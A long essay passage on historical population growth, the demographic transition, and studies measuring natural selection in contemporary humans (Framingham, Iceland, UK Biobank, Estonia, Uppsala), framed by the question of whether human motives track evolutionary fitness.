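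In 1798 the economist Thomas Malthus attributed slow population growth to two checks. When the population outgrew the economy, wages fell, and hunger, war and disease killed more people. Low wages also made couples postpone marriage, which reduced births. Lee judges that Malthus was right about at least preindustrial Europe, although the checks worked slowly. Women in western Europe married at about 25, many never married, and the average was four to five births per woman, compared with a biological limit of around 15 to 17 for a whole population.

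Puleston, Tuljapurkar and Winterhalder (2014), in *The Invisible Cliff*, modelled a farming society that settles new land. The society has plenty of food for a long time, then runs short quite suddenly. After that, more people die and fewer are born. Higher fertility makes the shortage come sooner.

Once a population has reached such a limit, its net reproduction rate must be about 1, however many children people want. Six births per woman with 34% of girls surviving and four births with 51% surviving both give one surviving daughter per woman. Parents in the first population might want children much more than parents in the second, but they would leave no more descendants. For most of the last 10,000 years, the number of surviving children is therefore weak evidence of how strongly people's motives favoured reproduction.

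Eighteenth-century England is the main exception to the rule that modern growth began with fewer deaths. Wrigley (2020), in *Population Growth*, reports that English growth sped up between 1680 and 1820 until it reached 1.5% a year, the highest rate in the country's history. E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield reconstructed the population from parish registers and attributed most of the acceleration to higher fertility, which rose chiefly because women married earlier and fewer stayed single. Reid and Davenport (2025), in *Reconsidering the drivers of population change*, also conclude that fertility did more than mortality to regulate English population growth.

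England's growth is the best historical case for the argument from human numbers, since people wanted to marry and have families, and the population grew when more of them could. But England had only about 1% of the world's people in 1820, and its young couples probably felt no more desire to marry than their grandparents had, though they could afford a household sooner.

### The demographic transition

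The demographic transition is the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones. Death rates usually fall first. Lee's figures show how the transition changed the whole world, though those for births and life expectancy before 1950 are partly guesswork.

| Year | Population (billions) | Life expectancy (years) | Children per woman | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.98 | 27 | 6.0 | 0.51% |
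| 1900 | 1.65 | 30 | 5.2 | 0.56% |
| 1950 | 2.52 | 47 | 5.0 | 1.80% |
| 2000 | 6.07 | 65 | 2.7 | 1.22% |

A life expectancy of 27 doesn't mean that most adults died at 27. Many people died in infancy and pulled the average down.

Vogl's rule for comparing the effects of births and deaths is that survival to motherhood rises roughly in proportion to life expectancy raised to the power of 0.9. By this rule, a girl's chance of surviving to become a mother rose by about 65% between 1800 and 1950. Births per woman fell by a sixth over the same period, but surviving children per woman still rose by more than a third. Between 1950 and 2000, survival rose by another third while births nearly halved, so surviving children per woman fell by about a quarter.

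Sweden has the oldest national birth and death records, which Vogl uses to trace the transition. In 1800, 27% of Swedish babies died before their first birthday, compared with 11% in 1900 and 0.3% in 2000. Deaths began to fall around 1800, but the total fertility rate stayed near 4.5 until about 1880. It did not fall enough to offset the effect of longer lives until about 1917. Each woman had no more children than before, but the yearly number of births rose during the nineteenth century because more girls lived to become mothers.

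In India the gap between births and deaths was wider. Lee puts life expectancy at around 24 years in 1920 and 62 by the early 2000s. Indian women continued to have about six children each until the mid-twentieth century, and fertility began to fall about 50 years after mortality did. Annual growth rose from less than 0.5% in 1900 to more than 2% by 1950, and the population quadrupled over the century.

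World population growth peaked in the 1960s at just over 2% a year, and in poorer countries it reached 2.5%. *The Global and Regional Impact of Mortality and Fertility Transitions, 1950–2000* (Heuveline 1999) calculates that a quarter of the six billion people alive in 2000, about 1.5 billion, would not have been alive without the fall in mortality since the middle of the century. Without that fall, the population would still have grown from 2.5 billion to about 4.5 billion, mostly because deaths had already fallen well below births by 1950.

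The answer depends on the starting date. The DHS Program's *Lower Fertility Rates Key to Slower Population Growth* reports that since the late 1960s, changes in fertility have had a larger effect on world population than changes in mortality, but in the opposite direction. The total fertility rate halved, from 4.93 to 2.47, which reduced population growth by more than longer lives increased it.

In France, births fell many decades before deaths did. The country therefore never had the wide gap between births and deaths that Sweden and India had, and its population grew much more slowly than its neighbours' in the nineteenth century.

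Population size also responds slowly to changes in how many children couples have. After a period of high growth, a country has many young adults, and together they have many babies even if each couple has only one or two. Vogl notes that Chinese fertility fell below replacement more than three decades ago, but deaths began to outnumber births only in the last few years. Today's population of eight billion therefore partly reflects how many children people's parents and grandparents had.

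### Why fewer people died

In the 1970s the physician Thomas McKeown argued that better living conditions, above all better food, caused most of the historical fall in European mortality. He reached this conclusion by ruling out other explanations. The economist Robert Fogel later supplied more direct evidence, estimating that higher calorie intake could explain nearly all of the fall in the nineteenth century. However, Vogl mentions that British royals before 1800 ate far better than commoners but lived no longer, which counts against this theory.

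Medicine's one early contribution was the smallpox vaccine of the 1790s. Lee adds that better storage and transport reduced deaths from famine, since food could reach places where the harvest had failed. After scientists showed in the late nineteenth century that germs cause disease, governments filtered drinking water, treated sewage and drained swamps, and Swedish life expectancy began to rise faster. The first effective drugs against bacterial infections, the sulfonamides, added about half a year to American life expectancy when doctors adopted them in the 1930s.

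In 1975, the demographer Samuel Preston compared countries' incomes with their life expectancies and found that people in the 1960s lived much longer than people at the same income level had in the 1930s. He attributed only 10 to 25% of the gain to higher incomes. Most of the rest presumably came from vaccines, insecticides, drugs and knowledge of hygiene, which poorer countries could adopt without first becoming rich. Vogl describes a rough consensus that improvements in food may have come first in the West, followed by public health and then medicine, whereas elsewhere all three arrived together.

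The cause of the fall in deaths affects how much of the growth can be credited to evolved motives. A farmer who grows more food and feeds it to hungry children is doing what foraging parents did, with better tools. A city engineer who chlorinates the water, like the fertiliser chemist, mostly helps strangers. If McKeown was right about the nineteenth century, more of that period's growth came from people feeding their own families. The much larger growth of the twentieth century depended more on work like the engineer's.

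### A side effect of technology

The engineers' part in this growth fits TekhneMakre's objection, in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, that human numbers are a side effect of technology people built for other ends. Power is useful for almost any goal. Creatures that cared only about music would still want food, health and knowledge of how the world works so that they could make music. If their numbers grew as a result, this would show that they were powerful, but not that they wanted descendants or had motives suited to producing them.

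A defender can reply that many of these "other ends" are proxies for fitness. Fear of death keeps adults alive to have and raise children. Curiosity probably helped foragers find food and avoid danger. The case for parental love is especially strong, since *The life-history trade-off between fertility and child survival* reports a suggestion that, for most of human evolution, reproductive success depended more on how many children survived than on how many were born. If so, a mother who boils water for her baby is acting on a motive that selection favoured because it kept babies alive.

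Population growth was not entirely a side effect of medical advances, because vaccines save few children unless parents care enough to have them vaccinated. Parents who do so will have, on average, more surviving children than parents who refuse. But Edward Jenner, who developed the smallpox vaccine, did not spread his alleles by saving millions of unrelated people.

Parental love also can't explain the timing, since Swedish parents presumably loved their children as much in 1800 as in 1900. By 1900 they had better food, cleaner water and a vaccine to help them keep their children alive.

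*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, the January 2026 post, goes further and suggests that people built industrial civilisation precisely because their drives were not fixed on reproduction, and that fewer people might be alive in 2026 if their ancestors had wanted babies more. The author argues that selection could easily have given humans a stronger sex drive or a greater obsession with babies, and that since it didn't, such changes must have had drawbacks, perhaps leaving less time to maintain a community or think about the environment.

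A commenter objected that nobody could define such a claim, let alone measure it, and the author conceded that it was the most speculative argument in the post. The argument requires knowing what would have happened over thousands of years to people with different desires. Some economic historians credit late marriage in England with giving young women time to learn skills, which gradually made the economy more productive. But English women were marrying earlier during the decades when industry began to grow rapidly.

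Evidence about individual families goes against the post's idea of a trade-off. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* finds that, before the demographic transition, children in large families were often less likely to survive, but the effect was rarely large enough that having fewer births would have left parents with more surviving children. A somewhat stronger drive to reproduce would probably have given most couples more surviving children, unless it harmed them in some other way.

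Even if the post is right about the population, natural selection could not have kept the drive weak in order to bring about industry, because industry is only about ten generations old. A weak drive that leaves its carriers with fewer children but enriches everyone would be like TekhneMakre's gene B, which makes a population grow but becomes less common within it. The growth would be a lucky consequence of human motives, much as in the side-effect objection.

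### How parents responded to lower child mortality

The two readings predict different behaviour from parents when fewer children die. If parents are still motivated to have as many descendants as they can raise, they should end up with larger surviving families, because each birth is now more likely to produce an adult. If they mainly want a family of a certain size, they should have fewer births and spend the time and money they save on other things.

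Economists' models tend to predict that lower child mortality leaves families with more surviving children. The economist Matthias Doepke tried several versions, and in every one births fell but the number of surviving children rose. Studies of real families have mostly found no such rise. For example, when the smallpox vaccine reached Sweden, areas where it prevented more early deaths had fewer births and about the same number of surviving children. Vogl concludes from this and other research that falling child mortality generally reduces births without changing the number of surviving children per family.

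Parents do respond to the loss of children. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, Jenna Nobles and colleagues found that Indonesian mothers who had lost children later had more births than other mothers. Birth rates also rose among other women in communities where many people had died. We would expect a working proxy to produce this response, but people seem to have been restoring their families and communities to their former size rather than raising as many children as they could.

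These findings are hard to reconcile with the enormous growth of the last two centuries unless parents adjusted slowly. If every couple had immediately reduced births to match the fall in child deaths, growth would have come mainly from adults living longer. Instead, fertility fell about 80 years later than mortality in Sweden and 50 years later in India, and the population multiplied in the meantime. The delay may have occurred partly because parents did not yet trust that their children would live, and partly because customs changed slowly.

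Lee notes that European couples lowered their birth rates by withdrawal, which needs no technology. The delay was therefore not simply a wait for better contraceptives. Couples could have had smaller families much earlier, so the large families of the nineteenth century may reflect a real wish for children as well as habit, though national records can't distinguish the two.

Comparing people within one country would be a better test, because they have the same sewers and vaccines. If human motives still lead people to turn power into descendants, those with the most money and status should leave the most surviving children. But in many countries, richer couples were among the first to have fewer children.

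## Natural selection measured in living populations

People living in the same country at the same time still differ in how many children they have, and natural selection continues if those differences correlate with heritable traits. Modern medicine has not changed this. Stephen Stearns, an evolutionary biologist at Yale, explains in Yale Alumni Magazine's *We’re not there yet* that selection is about reproductive success, "not just survival". Biologists can now measure it using medical studies, population registers and DNA databases that also record how many children each person had.

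### Opportunity, differential and gradient

The geneticist James Crow devised an index of how much selection is possible in a population, called the opportunity for selection. It is the variance in people's number of offspring (the average squared distance from the mean) divided by the square of the mean. If everyone had the same number of offspring, the index would be zero, and there would be no differences for selection to act on.

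Suppose that five girls are born. One dies in childhood and the other four become mothers:

| Mother | Age at first birth | Children |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3 |
| 2 | 24 | 2 |
| 3 | 28 | 2 |
| 4 | 32 | 1 |

The five girls have 1.6 children on average, with a variance of 1.04, so the opportunity for selection is 1.04 / 1.6², or 0.41. It divides into a mortality part and a fertility part:

I = P<sub>d</sub> / P<sub>s</sub> + (V / x²) / P<sub>s</sub>

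Here P<sub>d</sub> is the share who die before adulthood, P<sub>s</sub> is the share who survive, and x and V are the mean and variance of the number of children survivors have. The mortality part is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and the fertility part is (0.5 / 4) / 0.8 = 0.16.

*Opportunity for natural selection among some selected population groups of Northeast India* explains that the index is an upper limit, the rate at which fitness would rise if every difference in births and deaths were heritable. Much of the difference is luck. In *Lifetime reproductive output*, van Daalen and Caswell (2017) calculated the index for model populations in which everyone of the same age has the same chance of dying or giving birth. In 1950, for example, one baby was born for every four 26-year-old women in Japan, so each woman in the model has a one-in-four chance of giving birth at that age. Luck alone produces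 an index of 0.33 at Dutch birth and death rates for 1950, and 1.15 at the rates of the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania. None of this variance could cause evolution, because the people in the model are identical.

To find out whether selection is acting on a trait, biologists calculate a selection differential, which is the trait's average when each parent counts once per child minus its average when each parent counts once. The four mothers' average age at first birth is 26. Weighted by their number of children, the average is 24.5, so the differential is −1.5 years.

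The selection gradient is the slope of the line that best relates relative fitness to the trait. Researchers usually measure the trait in standard deviations (the square root of the variance, about 4.5 years here). For a single trait, the gradient then equals the differential in the same units, which is −1.5 / 4.5, or about −0.34. Mothers who started having children one standard deviation later had about 0.7 fewer children, roughly a third of the average family size.

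Evolution also requires heritability, the share of a trait's variation in one population at one time that is associated with genetic differences. The predicted change in the next generation is the selection differential multiplied by the heritability. If a fifth of the variation in age at first birth were heritable, and selection on fathers were the same, the next generation's average age at first birth would be 0.3 years lower, other things being equal.

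### The Framingham women

The best-known measurement of this kind comes from Framingham, Massachusetts, where doctors have followed residents' hearts and general health since 1948. Byars, Ewbank and colleagues (2010), in *Natural Selection in a Contemporary Human Population*, used the records of 2,238 women from two generations who had passed menopause. They measured selection on medical traits, estimated how heritable the traits were, and predicted how the women's descendants would differ from what they would have been without selection. Why Evolution Is True's *A new study on how humans are evolving* (2018) lists the predictions for ten generations:

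| Trait | Predicted change |
|---|---|
| Height | 2.1 cm shorter |
| Weight | 1.4% heavier |
| Total cholesterol | 3.6% lower |
| Systolic blood pressure | 1.9% lower |
| Age at first birth | From 26.18 to 25.74 |
| Age at menopause | 0.8 years later |

This amounts to a change of about two millimetres in height and 16 days in age at first birth per generation. Stearns, who worked on the study, told Medical News Today that such rates are medium to slow for living things. The demographer Douglas Ewbank, who did the statistical analysis, said in Time that a new school-lunch programme could wipe out the predicted changes.

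Selection on the timing of births can work much faster. *The Biodemography of Fertility* describes a historical Canadian population with high fertility norms in which selection lowered the age at first birth by about three years within 140 years, or around seven months per generation.

### Education scores in Iceland

Researchers with DNA data can also check whether the alleles associated with a trait are becoming rarer. For traits that depend on thousands of alleles, they use a polygenic score, which predicts the trait by adding up the alleles' small effects. The most detailed study of this kind used a score for educational attainment.

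In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (2017), Kong, Frigge and colleagues at deCODE Genetics calculated a genetic score for education from about 620,000 places in the genome, weighting each by its link to education in other countries. The company holds DNA from a large part of Iceland's population and a nearly complete family tree of the country. The score explained 3.7% of the variation in Icelanders' education.

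Among 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975, women had 0.084 fewer children for each standard deviation of the score, and men 0.054 fewer. The women averaged 2.84 children and the men 2.73. Since a parent passes on half of his or her alleles, the expected change per generation is

(−0.084 / 2) / 2.84 + (−0.054 / 2) / 2.73 ≈ −0.025 standard deviations

People with high scores also had their children later, which slows the spread of their alleles a little more. Allowing for this, Kong and colleagues calculated a fall of 0.0104 standard deviations per decade in the average score.

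They then compared this prediction with the average scores of 129,808 people born between 1910 and 1990. The raw average fell by 0.018 per decade, but this overstated the decline. People with high scores lived longer, so more of them were still alive to give DNA when the company collected its samples, which raised the average for the oldest generations. Among people born from 1940 onwards, who were mostly still alive, the score fell by 0.012 per decade. The agreement between the two methods is good evidence that the score declined. Kong and colleagues settle on a rate of 0.010 per decade, at which a fall of one standard deviation would take a thousand years.

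Women with high scores had smaller families only because they had fewer children before the age of 22. From then on, they had as many as other women. Selection on the score therefore depends on how common early births are, and could weaken or reverse if that changed. Kong and colleagues expect the direction and strength of selection to vary with social conditions.

They also estimate that the decline in the measured score lowers IQ by 0.038 points per decade. If the score captures only a fraction of the relevant genetic differences, and the rest are changing in the same way, the loss would be 0.30 points per decade. Meanwhile, average test results rose by about 3 points per decade in the twentieth century because people's environment changed. Kari Stefansson, who co-wrote the study, points out in deCODE's announcement that education levels had also been increasing for decades despite the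 selection.

A second uncertainty affects the IQ figures more than the decline in the score itself. Parents pass on alleles and also shape the home their children grow up in, so an education score partly reflects the advantages of having educated parents. The alleles may therefore affect schooling or test results less than the score suggests, but they still become rarer if their carriers have fewer children for any reason.

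### Britain's half a million volunteers

*Evidence of directional and stabilizing selection in contemporary humans* (Sanjak, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2018) estimated selection gradients for 217,728 women and 158,638 men in UK Biobank, a research database of about half a million British volunteers. The gradient for education was −0.061 in women, so women with one standard deviation more education had about 6% fewer children. In men it was −0.009. Shorter women and taller men had slightly more children than others of their sex.

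Sanjak and colleagues also estimated genetic correlations, which measure, on a scale from −1 to 1, how far two traits are associated with the same genetic variants. The correlation between a woman's age at first birth and her number of children was −0.59, the strongest in the study. For height and number of children in men, it was close to zero. Taller men had more children, but this doesn't seem to be making the next generation taller, perhaps because their advantage came from something that isn't inherited through DNA.

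A gradient can also be misleading about which trait matters. When Sanjak and colleagues analyzed education together with other traits, including age at first birth, women with more education had more children. Education seemed to reduce fertility mainly because educated women started having children later. Alleles linked to education would still become rarer, but as a side effect of selection on age at first birth.

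The gradients were about a tenth as large as those for other species. This seems to conflict with Stearns's view that humans evolve at a fairly ordinary rate. But studies of wild animals usually have small samples, which exaggerate the range of the estimates, so the gap between humans and other species may be smaller than it looks.

UK Biobank's volunteers are not typical of the British population. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, corrected for this by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, so that the sample matched the population on education, employment, health and other characteristics. They tested 33 polygenic scores. The correction increased the effects by 48% on average, and 23 scores showed clear selection after it was applied. Scores that predicted more education, higher earnings and better health were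 associated with having fewer children, and the pattern was similar in the volunteers' parents' generation.

Within Britain, selection was much stronger among people with low incomes or little education, and it reversed direction among women who had their first child at 22 or later. Schooling itself accounted for about a quarter of the typical effect. All of these people were born before 1970, so selection may differ in younger generations.

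American data show a similar pattern. PsyPost describes a study that compared people's polygenic scores with their number of children relative to others born in the same year, and extended the comparison to their siblings and grandchildren. In an extract in *Natural Selection in Modern Humans*, the researchers estimate a loss of 0.6 IQ points per generation, compared with 0.9 points every 30 years in Iceland. Selection was stronger on the score for self-rated health than on the score for education.

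These estimates can't explain differences between ethnic groups or countries. The two UK Biobank studies covered only white British people, and the Icelandic study covered only Icelanders. Each measured who had more children within one population, under that population's conditions. A genetic score built from European data may also predict poorly in other populations, so a difference in average scores between two populations may not reflect any genetic difference in the trait.

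### Disease and survival

Brigos-Barril, Vasallo and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic trade-offs in fertility and longevity explain the maintenance of disease-associated alleles*, compared people who all had a high genetic risk of a disease. For most diseases, those who became ill had more children than those who stayed healthy, but for diseases that begin early in life, they had fewer. The researchers conclude that some alleles survive because they help people reproduce when young and harm them only later. Poverty might explain part of the result, though, since it can go with both larger families and worse health.

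Another study looked for alleles that become rarer with age, which suggests that their carriers die sooner. According to Neuroscience News, the researchers compared age groups among more than 72,000 Han Taiwanese adults. They found 168 variants that seemed to be under selection, and in 159 cases selection appeared to be removing a harmful variant. This method doesn't count children, so an allele that kills people at 75 would become rarer among the old even if it had no effect on how many descendants its carriers left.

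Mills and Mathieson (2022) note in *The challenge of detecting recent natural selection in human populations* that older genetic methods usually detect selection over thousands of years. Large databases let researchers look for it over decades, but the results are harder to interpret.

### Estonia in the twentieth century

Meitern and Hõrak (2025), in *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*, avoided relying on volunteers by using population register records of all Estonians born between 1925 and 1977 who lived to at least 15. They divided each person's number of children by the average for people of the same sex and birth year, then related the result to when parents had their first and last child.

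The gradient for age at first birth was −0.30 among women with only primary education, −0.20 among those with secondary or vocational education, and −0.14 among those with higher education. In every group, mothers who started earlier had more children, but the advantage was about twice as large among the least educated as among the most educated. Men's gradients varied much less, from −0.18 to −0.21.

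Education had opposite effects in women and men. Women with primary education averaged 2.14 children and women with higher education 1.74, while men with primary education averaged 1.64 and men with higher education 1.98. The register probably exaggerates the gap among men, because it links a father to a child only if the mother names him, and Meitern and Hõrak suspect that the missing fathers are mostly less educated. The results on timing are less affected because they include only known parents.

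Meitern and Hõrak describe their gradients for education, which range from −0.32 to 0.21, as larger than those from UK Biobank. The two sets aren't directly comparable, because the Estonian figures compare each level of education with primary schooling, while the British ones give the effect of one standard deviation.

The Estonian records also show that social change can shift the age at first birth much faster than selection can. Women with higher education who were born in 1966 had their first child at 24.4 on average, and those born in 1977 at 27.4. The average rose even though women who had their first child younger had more children throughout. The selection measured at Framingham would take nearly seventy generations to move the average by three years.

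### Whether modern life has ended selection

Some biologists think selection on human reproduction has almost stopped. Henneberg and Rühli argue that falling child mortality removed one source of selection and birth control removed most of the other, because women now have one or two children regardless of how many they could bear. They build on Aitken's *The Global Decline in Human Fertility* (2024), which describes a hypothetical couple who could have fifteen children but choose careers instead, and an infertile couple who have three through medical treatment.

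They are clearly right about mortality, since the mortality part of Crow's index falls from 1 when half of all children die before adulthood to 0.01 when 1% die. But their version of the index doesn't divide the fertility part by the share of children who survive, so it understates the total for periods when many children died.

Their evidence on fertility is much weaker. It comes from small Polish samples. The fertility part of the index was 0.42 among 572 women in a rural area in 1963 and 0.10 among 31 schoolteachers in a small town in 1978. Women with the same job in the same town are likely to have families of similar size, so the teachers' figure is poor evidence about modern populations in general.

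In Finland, the fertility part of the index shows no steady decline. *Grandmother effects over the Finnish demographic transition* gives the means and standard deviations of family size, from which one can calculate it, leaving aside child deaths:

| Decade | Mean children | Standard deviation | Fertility part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760s | 5.53 | 3.65 | 0.44 |
| 1870s | 5.38 | 3.06 | 0.32 |
| 1900s | 3.50 | 2.60 | 0.55 |
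| 1970s | 2.15 | 1.11 | 0.27 |

The index rose sharply while family size was falling, presumably because some couples limited their families before others did. The figure for the 1970s may be too low. Finnish women have had fewer than two children on average since about 1970, so data with a mean of 2.15 probably omit some childless people.

A rise in the index doesn't prove that selection became stronger, either. If births were distributed among women at random, the variance would equal the mean, and the index would be one divided by the mean. It would be 0.17 for an average of six children and 0.5 for an average of two. In van Daalen and Caswell's model, the Dutch index rises from 0.33 at 1950 rates to 0.51 at 2009 rates by chance alone.

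Measured gradients are better evidence of the strength of selection than the opportunity for selection, which only sets an upper limit. A gradient in standard deviations can't exceed the square root of the opportunity for selection, so even the Polish teachers' value of 0.10 would allow a gradient as strong as 0.32. The British gradient for women's education requires a value of only 0.004. The opportunity for selection could therefore fall a long way and still allow selection as strong as researchers observe. Meitern and Hõrak also report that their gradients for reproductive timing are only slightly weaker than those from pre-industrial populations, which had far less birth control.

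Henneberg and Rühli have a better case about fecundity, the biological ability to have children, which is their main concern. A woman who could bear ten children has little advantage over one who could bear four if both want two. Selection on fecundity may have weakened while continuing on the behaviour that now determines family size, such as when people start having children.

Their forecast, however, is not credible. They predict that genetic infertility will affect 35% of couples in the next century and all couples by about 2300. Their formula adds a term based on √(μ/s) to the share of childless couples in every generation, where μ is the mutation rate and s is the strength of selection. In standard population genetics, √(μ/s) is the frequency at which a harmful recessive allele settles once mutation and selection balance, not the amount it gains each generation. Even without any selection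 against it, an allele would gain only about 0.001 percentage points per generation at their mutation rate of one in 100,000.

### What gradients can show about motives

The fact that selection continues does not show that human motives serve fitness, because selection also goes on in populations that are dying out.

A strong gradient might even seem to show that motives track fitness poorly. *Distinct genetic architecture in the tails of complex traits* (2026) treats a trait as optimal on average when people near the middle have the most children and neither higher nor lower values have an advantage. By that standard, most Estonian women started their families too late for their own fitness. If their motives had tracked fitness closely, we might expect them to have started earlier.

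But age at first birth may not have caused the whole difference. Women in good health or with a reliable partner may start earlier and have more children, and a woman without those advantages would not necessarily have more children if she started earlier too. The similar gradients in pre-industrial populations are also evidence against reading this one as a sign that evolved motives recently stopped serving fitness.

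Selection gradients also detect only differences between people. They can show that some people's traits serve their fitness better than others' do, but not whether the motives everyone shares lead to a shortfall in children. If only some people had the shortfall, and it were heritable, selection could reduce it over the generations.

Most of these studies also measured physical traits, schooling and the timing of births, which are only indirectly related to what people want. Wealth, rank and sexual partners are much closer to what evolved motives lead people to pursue.

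## Whether status, wealth and the wish for children still bring descendants

Among people who live by foraging, herding or traditional farming, men with high status tend to leave more surviving children than other men. The broadest summary of the evidence, *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016), pooled 288 results from 46 studies. It counted physical strength, hunting skill, wealth and political influence as forms of status, and related these to men's marriages, births, child deaths and surviving children. The average correlation was 0.19.

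Status therefore accounted for less than 4% of the differences between men. In other male primates, the figure for rank and mating success was 0.80 on a transformed scale, equivalent to an ordinary correlation of about 0.66. The human and primate figures aren't strictly comparable, because mating doesn't always produce surviving young. For surviving children, the measure closest to fitness, the human figure was about 0.30 in societies where some men have several wives and 0.19 in monogamous ones.

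Farming made little difference to the correlation, which was 0.18 among foragers, 0.17 among people who grow crops in garden plots and 0.18 among those who farm with ploughs. Status worked mainly by bringing men more mates and more births, and had little effect on child deaths. For example, *Polygyny without wealth* reports that among the BaYaka, foragers in Central Africa, men who were popular in a gift-giving game were more likely to have several wives, and that men with several wives had more living children for their age.

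Wealthier men also had larger families in preindustrial England. *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* describes a collection of about 15,000 men's wills from the sixteenth to the twentieth century, in which the wealthiest men left nearly twice as many offspring as the poorest. Poor families probably lost more children, and rich men had better chances of marrying. Dennig and Tarbush call the evidence from before the demographic transition mixed, but in most of these societies a man who got the wealth or rank he wanted could expect more descendants.

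### Vining's challenge

In *Social versus reproductive success* (1986), the population researcher Daniel Vining argued that people with more wealth, success or measured ability had fewer children in modern urban societies. This contradicted what he took to be the basic assumption of sociobiology, the evolutionary study of social behaviour, that individuals use favourable conditions to increase their genetic share of the next generation. The only exceptions were people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when, unusually, birth rates were rising. Sociobiologists had most often cited these people as evidence for the assumption.

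Vining measured relative fitness, and titled a later reply to a critic *Relative fitness is enough* (1987). PhilArchive lists 27 commentaries on the original article. The anthropologist William Irons called the findings "useful data" but wanted to "rethink the theory". Martin Daly and Margo Wilson titled their commentary "A theoretical challenge to a caricature of Darwinism".

Donald Symons's later *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* suggests why Vining's data needn't have alarmed Darwinians. If selection built motives that worked in the past, evolutionary theory doesn't predict that people will maximise their offspring in conditions their ancestors never met. The data would still be a problem for the argument from population growth, because that argument requires the motives to work now.

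*Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies* (Pérusse, 1993) reports no correlation between status and number of children in a representative sample of French-Canadian men. But status accounted for as much as 62% of the variation in potential conceptions, which Pérusse estimated from how often the men had sex. Pérusse concluded that high-status men would have had more children if contraception and monogamy had not prevented it. The 62% figure could be too high, because it presumably relies on men's own accounts of their sex lives, and high-status men may exaggerate more than others. Even so, the study suggests that status still helped men get more sex, but that this largely no longer led to more children.

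### Four generations in Uppsala

Several theorists have built models in which a small family serves fitness in the long run because its better-educated, richer children go on to have more descendants. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan proposed instead that low fertility reduces fitness. In Kaplan's account, people evolved to strive for wealth and status, and to limit their families to achieve them, because wealth and status used to predict whether children would survive and reproduce. Modern labour markets have made competing for them much more expensive, while nearly all children now survive whatever their parents' wealth or status.

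Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested the two explanations on 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. They took the social position and family size of the group's parents from hospital and census records. They then used national registers to follow nearly all of the group and their descendants until 2009, by which time almost all of the group's grandchildren and many of their great-grandchildren had been born. The parents had 3.2 children on average, and the Uppsala group had 1.7.

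Children from small families were more successful. Those from families of one or two had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher and incomes 0.21 standard deviations higher than those from families of seven or more, after allowing for social position and several facts about the birth. They were also much more likely to go to university, especially if their parents had high-status jobs. Most of these advantages persisted over the next two generations but weakened. Parental family size explained 2.0% of the variation in education in the Uppsala group, 1.1% among their children and 0.3% among their grandchildren.

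The advantages did not lead to more descendants. Later generations of small families were no more likely to survive to 16 or marry by 40, and they did not have more children. Goodman and colleagues also estimated each person's long-term fitness by multiplying each living descendant's expected number of further children, at 2009 birth and death rates, by that descendant's relatedness to the person, then adding up the results. A grandchild expected to have 1.6 more children would add 1.6 × ¼, or 0.4. People from families with seven or more children scored 0.12 standard deviations higher than people from families with one or two, even though more of them had died young.

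Fitness rose in nearly a straight line with number of children, without levelling off even among the largest families, so the best number for fitness was far above the average of 1.7. If quality could make up for quantity, people with a moderate number of children should have had the highest fitness.

The correlation between a person's number of children and estimated fitness was 0.84. Part of this correlation is automatic, since people without children can't have grandchildren, but a strong trade-off between having many children and those children's own reproduction would have weakened it. The correlation with fitness was 0.97 for number of grandchildren. It was only 0.73 for great-grandchildren, because many had yet to be born. Low-status families had more great-grandchildren by 2009 mainly because each generation had started having children earlier.

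High social position did not itself reduce fitness. Children of unskilled workers had fitness 0.10 standard deviations lower than children of parents in the highest-status jobs, largely because more of the men from poor families remained childless. Limiting family size left parents with fewer descendants, but it was also a way to improve their children's social position.

The Uppsala results are hard to reconcile with the idea that having fewer children eventually leaves more descendants. However, they cover one Swedish generation and its descendants, and people who chose large families may have differed from others in ways the registers didn't record. The pattern may also have been different when more children died. In *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland*, Lynch (2016) used two centuries of Icelandic family trees and found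 that each additional sibling shortened a person's life on average. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* likewise reports a trade-off between the number of children and their later success among Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A tendency to limit births for the sake of existing children could have served fitness in those conditions, at least for some parents.

### Lifetime income

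Later Swedish data show that Vining's pattern isn't a fixed feature of rich societies. Kolk (2022), in *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing*, used tax records for people born in Sweden between 1940 and 1970, leaving out those who emigrated or died early. Kolk added up each person's income over many years because income at 25 is a poor guide to income at 50, and women often earn less for a time after having a baby.

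Richer Swedish men had more children in every generation. Men in the lowest income groups averaged fewer than 1.5, and men in higher groups well over two. The average in the top group was close to 3.5 for men born in 1940 and 2.5 for later generations. The richest men in the later generations therefore had at least 1.7 times as many children as the poorest, not far below the ratio in the English wills. The Swedish and English groups aren't equivalent, and the top Swedish ones are tiny, but richer men's relative advantage in number of children seems almost as large in Sweden as it was in preindustrial England.

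Women with very low incomes had the most children among those born in 1940 but the fewest among those born in 1960. In the later group, women with incomes a little above the middle of the range had the most. These incomes include child allowances and parental-leave pay, which go mostly to mothers and so strengthen the link between higher income and more children. When Kolk counts only pay from work in *Income and fertility*, the link is positive only for the youngest women in the data.

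*Trading off or having it all* (Boschini, Håkanson and colleagues, 2011) found a similar change among Swedes born between 1945 and 1962. Career and family increasingly went together for men, and the conflict between them eased for women. Kolk suggests that subsidised childcare and paid leave helped, and that upper-class preferences for small families had by then spread to everyone else.

Evidence from other countries is less favourable to the argument from human numbers:

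| Country | People | Relationship with number of children |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Women | Higher income goes with fewer surviving children |
| Chile | Women past childbearing age | Higher social position goes with fewer children |
| Japan | Women born 1956–1970 | A university degree goes with fewer children |
| Japan | Women born 1971–1975 | A university degree makes no clear difference |

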